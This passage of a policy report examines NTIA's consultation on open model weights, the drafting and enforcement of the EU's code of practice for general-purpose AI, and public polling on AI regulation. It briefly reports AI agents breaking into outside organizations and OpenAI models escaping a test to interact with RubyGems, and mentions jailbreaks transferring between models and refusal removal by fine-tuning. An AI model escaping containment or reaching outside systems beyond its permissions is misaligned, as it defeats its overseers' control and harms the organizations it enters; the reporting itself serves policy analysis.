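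Fine-tuning can add abilities too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that someone had fine-tuned Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, less than a month after its release. They trained it on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final" once the weights are public. The example shows how quickly people can adapt a model, but not that anyone made it dangerous, since doctors use these viruses to deliver gene therapy.

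Taking down the original copy may not even be possible. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. A website can delete its copy of a model. This helps more with very large models, because few people can run them without renting a data centre. Weights can also become public by accident. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) mentions leaks of an early Llama model and a Mistral model.

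The same lack of control has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can look inside the model, measure its energy use or check whether it has memorized private data. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, told NTIA that online services often don't give researchers the access they need for such work, and may change the model without notice. It also said that researchers had used a Llama model to develop a method for stealing part of a closed model's weights, which gave developers of closed models a chance to fix the problem. But attackers can learn from open models too. According to NTIA, one jailbreak found on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

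Developers also have options between open and closed release, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers or widening access in stages while they look for problems.

### What did NTIA ask, and what did people answer?

In its February 2024 request for comment, NTIA first asked about definitions, including whether weights are "widely available" once 10,000 organizations have them or only once a million do. It also asked about risks, benefits, safeguards, legal and business issues, possible rules, and how to make decisions that would still work as the technology changes.

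One question was whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public. MIRI answered that this was probably impossible with existing methods. It said research on two kinds of future model might help: models that run only on special chips, and "self-destructing" models that are hard to fine-tune for particular harmful tasks. The second method can't make a model safe if the model already has the dangerous ability.

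MIRI was among the respondents most worried about open weights, but it didn't think the models of 2024 were likely to cause a catastrophe. It even saw a case for making them more open, so that more researchers could study them. It mainly wanted to set a precedent for stronger models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, published excerpts from its own expert's submission in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024). The submission concentrated on competition with China.

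Hugging Face opposed broad limits on releasing model weights, as did the Center for Data Innovation and the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group generally wary of regulation. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, wanted officials to stop discussing the risks in vague terms. The table compares some of the main arguments.

| Respondent | Claim | Evidence offered | A good reply |
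|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Developers should publish weights only if they can be confident of causing no significant harm | Users can remove safeguards cheaply, and no test can rule out abilities that someone discovers later | If no test can give that confidence, the rule would also block harmless models |
| Withers | Publishing the most advanced American models would undercut export controls on chips | Chinese developers could download models that they lacked the chips to train | Rivals who rely on American models may invest less in their own, as Withers himself noted |
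| OpenAI | A developer can stop attackers if they must use its servers | It had disrupted state-affiliated groups that used ChatGPT for cyber operations | Those groups had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available |
| Hugging Face | The risks are mostly like those of other software, so rules should target harmful uses | The models used for the most pressing harms, such as fake intimate images, are small and easy to train | This says little about larger models that might help with weapons |
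| Open Technology Institute | Officials should study and define the added risk precisely | Models range from fully closed to fully open, so a single label hides important differences | Precise evidence may arrive only after someone has published the weights |
| Databricks | Developers should be free to publish even frontier models | The benefits substantially outweigh the added risks | The frontier moves, so a judgement about the models of 2024 may not apply to later ones |

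The developers' positions tended to match their businesses. OpenAI sold access to closed models, while Databricks and Meta published weights. Hugging Face relied on people sharing models on its site. NTIA therefore needed evidence that didn't depend on the respondents' own judgement of the benefits, though these interests are no reason to dismiss their arguments.

### How far behind are open models?

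If open models trail closed ones by two years, a government can study a dangerous ability in a closed model and still act before anyone can download a model with the same ability, but if the lag is a few months, the government may have no time to act. NTIA therefore asked how long the lag was and how it would change.

| Respondent | Estimate in 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About two years | Mixtral 8x7B compared with GPT-3.5 |
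| Center for AI Policy | About 18 months | Benchmark scores of the leading open and closed models |
| Stability AI | Eight to ten months, and shrinking | Llama 2 and Falcon-180B compared with GPT-3.5 |
| Unlearn.AI | Six months to a year | Open models that matched OpenAI's closed ones |
| Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | No reliable general figure | Funding, data, computing costs and business plans vary too much |

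MIRI and Stability AI gave very different estimates of how long open models took to match GPT-3.5. MIRI counted 21 months, from March 2022 to December 2023. Stability AI's figure of eight months fits the time between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the release of Llama 2 in July 2023. Both estimates are defensible, since OpenAI had offered versions of GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT, and people can disagree about which open model first matched it.

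Stability AI's evidence that the gap was shrinking is weaker. The company said an open model, GPT-J, had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2. But OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, about nine months after announcing the model, and by that measure the gap had hardly changed.

The respondents also disagreed about whether open models would fall further behind closed ones. Withers thought they might, because training a leading model would soon cost more than $1 billion, leading companies had become more secretive about their methods, and good training data was getting scarcer. Mistral had already kept its best model, Mistral Large, closed. Hugging Face expected money and secrecy to matter less, and cited a report that Databricks had trained a competitive model for $10 million.

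So far, the lag has not grown as Withers feared it might. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. AISI put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These figures also depend on which tests the researchers choose, and an open model can match a closed one on a benchmark but do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks. Even so, both estimates are much shorter than the two years MIRI estimated, and shorter than most of the other estimates NTIA received.

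Frontier training was expensive, as Withers predicted, but enough companies, including several in China, had commercial or strategic reasons to fund strong models and publish the weights.

### Marginal risk

Most of the respondents quoted by NTIA wanted it to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what people can already do. NTIA adopted this approach and counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

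1. It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from technologies such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond the risk from those already released.

The third condition applied specifically to proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction can't do much about models that people have already downloaded.

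Both sides used the concept of marginal risk. GitHub, a site for sharing software, told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk didn't justify restrictions. Meta wanted risks compared with those of both older technologies and closed models. MIRI argued that a model can combine information in ways a search engine can't, and explain it at a level that suits the user. The Johns Hopkins center accepted the concept despite its concerns about biological models.

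#### Better safeguards on closed models raise the marginal risk

Hugging Face listed conditions under which open weights could be riskier than online access to a closed model. The attacker must need fine-tuning that the online service doesn't allow, the service must automatically recognize malicious content, and its safeguards must resist simple tricks. In 2024, such tricks often got past the safeguards of closed models.

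The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Suppose 100 people a year ask a closed model for help with a weapon, and its safeguards stop 20 of them. The other 80 get help anyway, so publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds at most 20 cases. If better safeguards later stop 95 people, publishing the same weights could add 95 cases, so the marginal risk is nearly five times as high even though the published model's abilities haven't changed.

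Open models may have added little risk in 2024 partly because closed models were badly protected. If closed developers improve their safeguards, the marginal risk of open models is likely to rise, even if open models themselves stay the same.

#### Small increases can add up

A regulator that compares each model with those already released could also miss how small risks add up. Suppose ten releases each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points. The regulator might approve every one because the increase is small, but together they raise the chance by one percentage point.

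NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. But its third condition, applied to one release at a time, could still justify releases on that basis. A regulator could avoid this by measuring the total increase in risk from a fixed starting date. It would still make sense to allow an open model that added nothing to what an earlier one could do, because blocking it would deprive users of the model without making anyone safer.

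#### What the evidence showed in 2024

NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public information on the internet did. It noted one possible exception, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even with good instructions, an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill.

The evidence on cyberattacks was less clear. NTIA thought the largest short-term effect might be on phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords. Skilled hackers already had free tools and might not bother to change their methods.

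Some of the best-documented harm came from models too small to meet the official definition. Offenders were making child sexual abuse images with open models that had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, the minimum NTIA used. That minimum was also becoming a poor guide to ability. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. A ban on publishing "dual-use foundation models" would therefore not have covered the models used for this abuse, but would have blocked some larger models that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

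### What did NTIA recommend?

In July 2024 NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and leaving open models alone or actively promoting them. It chose monitoring and advised against restricting weights for now.

NTIA's *Recommendations* describes a three-step process. The government would first collect evidence, partly by testing closed models, because open models would probably gain the same abilities later. It could require audits where the law allowed. For each risk, officials would maintain indicators, thresholds and a list of possible responses.

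Officials would then compare the evidence with those thresholds. They would also measure the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

If a threshold was crossed, the government could restrict the weights or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling the physical materials needed for a weapon. NTIA wanted officials to act when the marginal risks "substantially" outweighed the marginal benefits.

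An appendix to the report showed how this might work for a weapon made with a model's help. The response depends on who could make it with that help and how hard the materials are to get. In the table, M means restricting models, including open weights; P means restricting physical materials; and F means security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models.

| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
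|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | M, P or F | M, P or F | M, P or F | P or F |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | M, P or F | M, P or F | M or P | P |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | M, P or F | M, P or F | M or P | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | M | M | Nothing | Nothing |

For example, if someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting the model or the materials. If making it required a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing.

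The table is important to the debate over open weights because it shows that restricting the model is only one way to prevent an attack and may not be the cheapest. But it leaves out how many people the weapon could kill. A small chance that a specialist with a doctorate could start a pandemic might justify action even if the materials were heavily regulated. NTIA said that the table was only an illustration and that evaluators might need separate profiles for different risks, so a real version could correct this omission.

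### Did the recommendations follow from the comments?

The 2024 decision not to restrict weights fits the comments well. Supporters of open models saw little evidence of added harm, and MIRI agreed that existing models probably weren't catastrophic. Commenters disagreed mainly about future models, which NTIA could not test.

NTIA's preference for monitoring follows fairly naturally from respondents' disagreement about basic facts, such as the length of the lag. NTIA added that banning open models would deprive researchers and regulators of some of the evidence they needed.

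The comments don't settle who should bear the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to show that publishing a model was safe, while NTIA wanted significant evidence of danger before the government intervened. If tests are inconclusive, MIRI's approach keeps the weights private and NTIA's lets the developer publish them. More evidence would reduce the number of such cases but couldn't determine how officials should treat the rest.

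A government can later lift a mistaken restriction, but nobody can reverse a release, which favours MIRI's approach. However, NTIA pointed out that restrictions could slow safety research and drive companies and skilled workers abroad. For most models, those drawbacks seem likely to outweigh a small and uncertain risk. MIRI's approach is more convincing for a model that tests suggest might help someone cause a pandemic, because the possible harm is much greater than the harm from waiting.

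NTIA also recognized that, under its approach, evidence that would justify restrictions might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. Testing closed models first was supposed to solve this, but it works only if open models lag far enough behind for the government to respond.

### Would there be enough time to act?

NTIA took five months to go from its request for comments to a report, which was only advisory. If open models trail closed ones by four months, developers could publish the weights of a comparable model before a similar consultation finished.

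AISI's upper estimate of seven months would leave a little more time, but officials would still have to detect the ability, agree on a response and carry it out. They would do better to settle the thresholds and legal powers in advance, and use those months only to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

Earlier access to closed models would also help. The lag usually starts when a closed model is released to the public, but its developer may have been testing it for weeks or months by then. The voluntary 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 could add a month to a four-month period for preparation, if the developer takes part and officials know what to look for.

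#### Was the monitoring ever set up?

In a fact sheet, NTIA called for an ongoing government program to collect and evaluate evidence. Parts of this program exist, but it appears to be incomplete. No agency seems to have published a list of risks from open models with indicators and thresholds, or regular measurements of the runway.

NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have supplied some of the missing information. The department's testing centre has examined some open models, including DeepSeek's in 2025, but by November 2026 it was no longer publishing its research.

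The classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 is the closest equivalent to one of NTIA's thresholds, but outsiders can't tell whether officials use it to track open models. Epoch AI and AISI, through their estimates, are therefore doing some of the work that NTIA wanted the US government to do.

#### The Trump administration's policy

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left the decision to publish weights mainly to developers. It went further than NTIA, which had also supported openness but wanted the government to be ready to restrict it.

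One of the administration's reasons was that foreign companies and researchers might otherwise build on Chinese models. NTIA had similarly suggested in 2024 that open American models could help the United States influence international standards and strengthen its alliances. The growth of Chinese open models since then has made that argument stronger. It has also weakened the case for an American ban, which would do little good if attackers could download an equally capable model from China.

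Withers suggested a compromise that still makes sense. The United States could encourage developers to publish models about as good as China's, or slightly better, while discouraging them from publishing the most advanced American ones. This would keep American open models competitive without giving away the full lead. Officials would have to compare the two countries' models regularly, which is another reason to set up proper monitoring.

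The administration's support for openness could conflict with its concern about cyberattacks. If an American company planned to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5, officials would have to choose between these priorities before the release, because the export controls they used in June would be of little use afterwards. Some of NTIA's respondents argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software, so a ban might face a serious court challenge.

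#### Proposals for releases that nobody can reverse

Newer proposals mostly avoid a general ban. The British business committee wants stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, and Hassabis's standards body would eventually test frontier models whether or not their weights were open. Both would want more evidence before developers publish a model's weights than before they put the model online.

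That evidence should include tests of modified versions. MIRI said evaluators should try to get dangerous help from a model using every feasible improvement that can be made after training. For open weights, this would mean removing the refusals and fine-tuning the model on relevant specialist data. Withers warned that governments might have private collections of hacking tools and records that could make a model much better at cyberattacks, so tests using only public data could underestimate the danger.

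Staged release, an option NTIA described, would give testers more time. A developer could offer a model online for three months, give selected researchers the weights, and publish them if no serious problem emerged. If open models would otherwise trail closed ones by four months, this would increase the lag to about seven. Hospitals and other users who need to run models privately would have to wait, and small developers might struggle to pay for three months of hosting.

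These drawbacks would make a waiting period hard to justify for every open model. It would be easier to justify for a frontier model that approaches a published danger threshold, especially if other countries adopted the same rule. If they didn't, a waiting period would still keep the most capable American weights private for longer, but it would protect people only until a developer elsewhere published the weights of an equally capable model.

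## What happened when the EU drafted its code of practice with stakeholders?

In autumn 2024, the EU invited about 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society to help draft detailed rules for general-purpose AI models. This was a more ambitious method than NTIA's consultation on open weights earlier that year, in which officials read the comments and then wrote the report themselves.

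### The binding law and the voluntary code

The EU AI Act sets the binding duties for a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities or for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

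Providers of models with systemic risk, the category that the EU's compute threshold is meant to identify, have further duties. The lawyer Stijn Huijts listed them in September 2026:

- evaluate the model, including with red-team tests
- reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act states these duties briefly. For example, it requires a provider to evaluate its model but doesn't specify how many tests to run or who should run them. The code of practice fills in such details. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others must show this another way. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

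The code is voluntary in a different sense from the promises that American companies made to the White House in 2023, because a company that refuses to sign it is still bound by the duties behind it. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) stated that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. The code is also temporary, and formal European standards are supposed to replace it.

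### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, called for participants on 30 July 2024. According to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), registration closed on 25 August, so people had less than four weeks to sign up, while much of Europe was on holiday. A separate consultation on the code drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September.

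Thirteen independent experts wrote each draft and decided which of the participants' comments to use. The AI Office had appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups.

| Working group | Chair or co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
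| Governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake |

Three of the four groups worked on systemic risk, although only a few companies have models in that category. Bengio is one of the founders of modern AI research and a prominent voice on its dangers, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament.

| Version | Published | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days |
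| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None |

The first draft contained little detail, partly because the chairs had not had time to write more. Participants therefore had only two chances to comment on detailed rules. The final code was due in early May 2025 but came out about ten weeks late, just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

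### Did the companies have privileged access?

In April 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published the best-known criticism of the process, *Coded for Privileged Access*. They interviewed participants, obtained lobbying papers, and found that the AI Office had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, while the other participants, about 350 organizations, could attend only the working groups and plenary meetings.

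Those meetings allowed very little discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, though they could react with emojis. The head of the European Writers Council didn't have a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

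Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the numbers, since fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the list for the provider workshops, so there were probably just over 30 providers among nearly 400 approved organizations. But providers could question the chairs in small workshops, which gave them much more influence than a charity whose question came eleventh in a vote.

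The European Commission's own announcements confirm that access was unequal. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the first draft drew on the public consultation and a workshop for providers. Civil society groups had to wait much longer for workshops of their own. In the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs still only "plan to invite" them. A participant from the free-speech group Article 19 reported that when the chairs held one, they said only minor changes were still possible.

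It was reasonable to hold the workshops. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act gives providers the leading role in drawing up the code and other groups a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Officials also need to know whether a company can carry out a proposed test. But these reasons don't explain why, according to the investigators' sources, the other participants never received the promised minutes.

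The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had worked with Microsoft to introduce its AI tools to French companies. Its partners, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, also had ties to large technology firms. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters, and could therefore influence which arguments the chairs noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups decided to complain to the European Ombudsman.

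The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the investigators' questions before the report came out. In published statements, the chairs said they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible, and the Commission emphasized that independent experts had written the drafts. Neither statement resolves the complaint, because independent experts can still hear more from one side than the other.

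### What changed from draft to draft?

#### The list of systemic risks

The list of systemic risks determines what providers must test for. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft required providers to assess "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but only to consider a second group of additional risks.

Large-scale illegal discrimination was at first in the compulsory group of risks. In their papers, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the chairs to make it optional, and the third draft did so.

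This sequence suggests that the companies influenced the list, but the chairs may also have had a legal reason. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must arise from the unusually high capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that reading poorly, because even a fairly simple model can reject job applicants unfairly. But CDT points out that the Act's introduction names discrimination among its examples of systemic risk, so the chairs could have kept it on the compulsory list.

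*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, made a similar argument about harmful manipulation. It asked the chairs to make this risk optional too, because the risk depends largely on how a company builds a model into a product. The final code still requires providers to assess it, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over those.

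The code's final list of risks is quite strong on dual-use models, since it covers all three dangers that Biden's 2023 order gave as examples and adds manipulation. People worried about discrimination or privacy have much more reason to feel that the process failed them.

#### Outside evaluators

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The second draft made it easier for providers to exempt themselves from this requirement, and the third partly reversed that change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the partial reversal but thought the third draft's safeguards as a whole were considerably weaker than the first's.

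Industry groups called the external assessments burdensome. The unsigned paper said the code should encourage them only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked enough in-house expertise, and it could find qualified assessors. The paper argued that few such assessors existed and that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing.

The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The code left out the most important concession proposed in the paper, an exemption for companies with good testers of their own.

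#### Near misses

The third draft also called on providers to record and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The unsigned paper called for reports only of confirmed serious incidents, and the final code is much closer to that position on this point. Providers must report serious incidents, and those reports include near misses mainly as background information. That leaves a gap similar to the one in California's incident-reporting rules.

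### Did the code go beyond the Act?

Companies complained throughout the drafting that the code required more than the law did. In a confidential paper about the second draft, Meta called the code "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter pushing back against the code, according to Euronews (2025).

In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Hugging Face thought the third draft included two badly chosen categories of risk but also weakened the transparency rules, according to its *EU AI Act* (2025). Hugging Face was on the list for the provider workshops, so the providers did not all want the same thing.

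The companies had a fair point about external testing if the Act leaves the choice of method to them, and the members of parliament had one about discrimination, which the Act names. The code is voluntary, so a company that finds a measure excessive can comply with the Act in another way. That weakens the companies' complaint but doesn't remove it, because officials who have approved one method will probably compare every other method with it.

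The chairs said they had to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as the technology changed. Virkkunen promised that the code would not add any burden. Taken literally, that promise would be hard to keep if companies had to do anything new, but by making it she signaled to them that the Commission was listening.

The companies also had influence outside the workshops because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A voluntary code that no leading developer signed would have been embarrassing for the Commission, so the drafters had to care more about losing Google than about losing a charity. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. Equal access to meetings would have made the process fairer, but it would not have removed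 this imbalance.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting, when other participants could no longer comment in writing.

### Who signed?

By March 2026, 24 providers had signed the code, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names the main ones and the exceptions:

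| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | Elon Musk's xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The partial signature suggests that other parts of the code were harder to accept than the safety rules. A source who worked on the code likewise told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation but fought much harder over copyright.

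Meta refused to sign the code despite the concessions, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission and the board of national representatives have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to meet the Act's duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Meta has to convince officials that its own methods are adequate too.

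### Which models do the rules cover?

The code explains what providers should do, and separate Commission guidelines explain which models and companies the rules cover. In March 2025 the Commission was still promising guidance on basic matters, such as when a company counts as having placed a model on the market and what happens when another company fine-tunes it. It then consulted on the guidelines and published them in July 2025, about a week after the code.

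People commented on drafts of the code before they knew exactly which models it would affect. A small company might have spent weeks on the transparency rules and then found that its model was exempt. The AI Office developed a template for training-content summaries separately from the code and presented the feedback on it to the transparency working group.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply with these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, far more than the maximum penalties in California and New York.

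The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which could help make up for the lack of staff if people use them.

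The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with it. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

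In October, Virkkunen said the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organizations. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the first requests, from August, so she may have been describing those rather than new ones.

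In an earlier case from May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI had signed the code, but signing did not guarantee that it would report an incident.

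### Models used only inside a company

The summer's incidents also revealed a possible gap in the Act. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, but a developer can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments about whether the Act covers models that are used internally but not released.

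The text gives several reasons to think it doesn't:

- The Act covers AI systems once a company puts them into service, but it covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market.
- Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
- It exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, and models made solely for scientific research.
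- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

Pistillo finds two ways around these provisions. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines offer some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes. But this reading would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and lawmakers presumably meant the two terms to differ.

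He finds the other route more persuasive. A company that wants a model to write code or run experiments has to connect it to tools, data and computers. This creates an AI system, which the company puts into service when its staff start using it. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models would apply.

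This argument is strongest for a coding agent that a company's European staff use every day. It is weaker for a model in a short test, or one that only staff in California use, because the Act requires some connection to the EU. The same recital contains the exemption for internal processes, so a court would have to decide how the two parts fit together. A model that helps build the company's next product might not qualify for the exemption, because its work could be essential to something the company sells.

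Experts disagree about whether the Act covers the tests that went wrong. Huijts concludes that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, partly because the Act is a product law and these models were not yet products. The Commission told her that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. That makes sense for a model the company later sells, but it doesn't settle whether the duties apply to one that never reaches the market.

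The Commission's position on RubyGems suggests broader coverage, because if OpenAI had to report that incident, the Act must apply to at least some escapes during testing. The Act's exemption for testing also does not cover tests "in real world conditions". A company could argue that it intended a closed test and that the model left without permission, but it would be strange for worse containment to reduce the company's duties.

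The Act's strongest sanction lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Even if the Act applies, that may be of little use against a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested checking whether signatories had kept their promises in the code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also suggested clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access.

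California avoided much of this uncertainty with SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally. The EU could add a similar sentence to the AI Act, but the Commission said in September 2026 that it already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

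## Does the wider public agree with those who respond?

People decide for themselves whether to answer a consultation. They have to hear about it, care enough to reply and find the time, which favours companies and people with strong opinions. A survey organization instead chooses whom to ask, including people who may never have thought about AI policy.

If it picks them at random, it can also calculate how far its result may be from the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin of error is at most

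1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is nearly the same for a small country as for a large one. The formula for this margin doesn't apply to a consultation, however many people reply, because those who don't reply may think quite differently from those who do.

A good British example is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers used a standing panel whose members had joined after a random invitation. Of the 5,650 members they approached in late 2024, 3,513 (62%) took part. They included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian people, because surveys often miss these groups.

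Other pollsters use opt-in panels, which anyone can join online. That brings back some self-selection, although people join to answer surveys in general rather than because they care about AI. Pollsters adjust the results to match the population on traits such as age and education, but they can't adjust for differences they haven't measured.

Surveys also can't give officials facts they lack, which is what consultations do best. In 2024, a trade association told the US Commerce Department that collecting companies' secrets by email was risky, which officials would not have learned from a poll.

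### What do people want?

In the British survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The survey mostly concerned particular uses, such as cancer scans and driverless cars, so it is weak evidence of public attitudes to frontier models. The institute's next poll, of 1,928 adults in late 2025, was only about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

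American polls in 2026 asked about the options more directly. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, used opt-in panels to survey 1,007 likely voters for *AI Toplines* (2026), which is especially useful because it gives the full wording of every question. A week later, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in September with a survey of 1,202 adults.

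| Option | What the pollster asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
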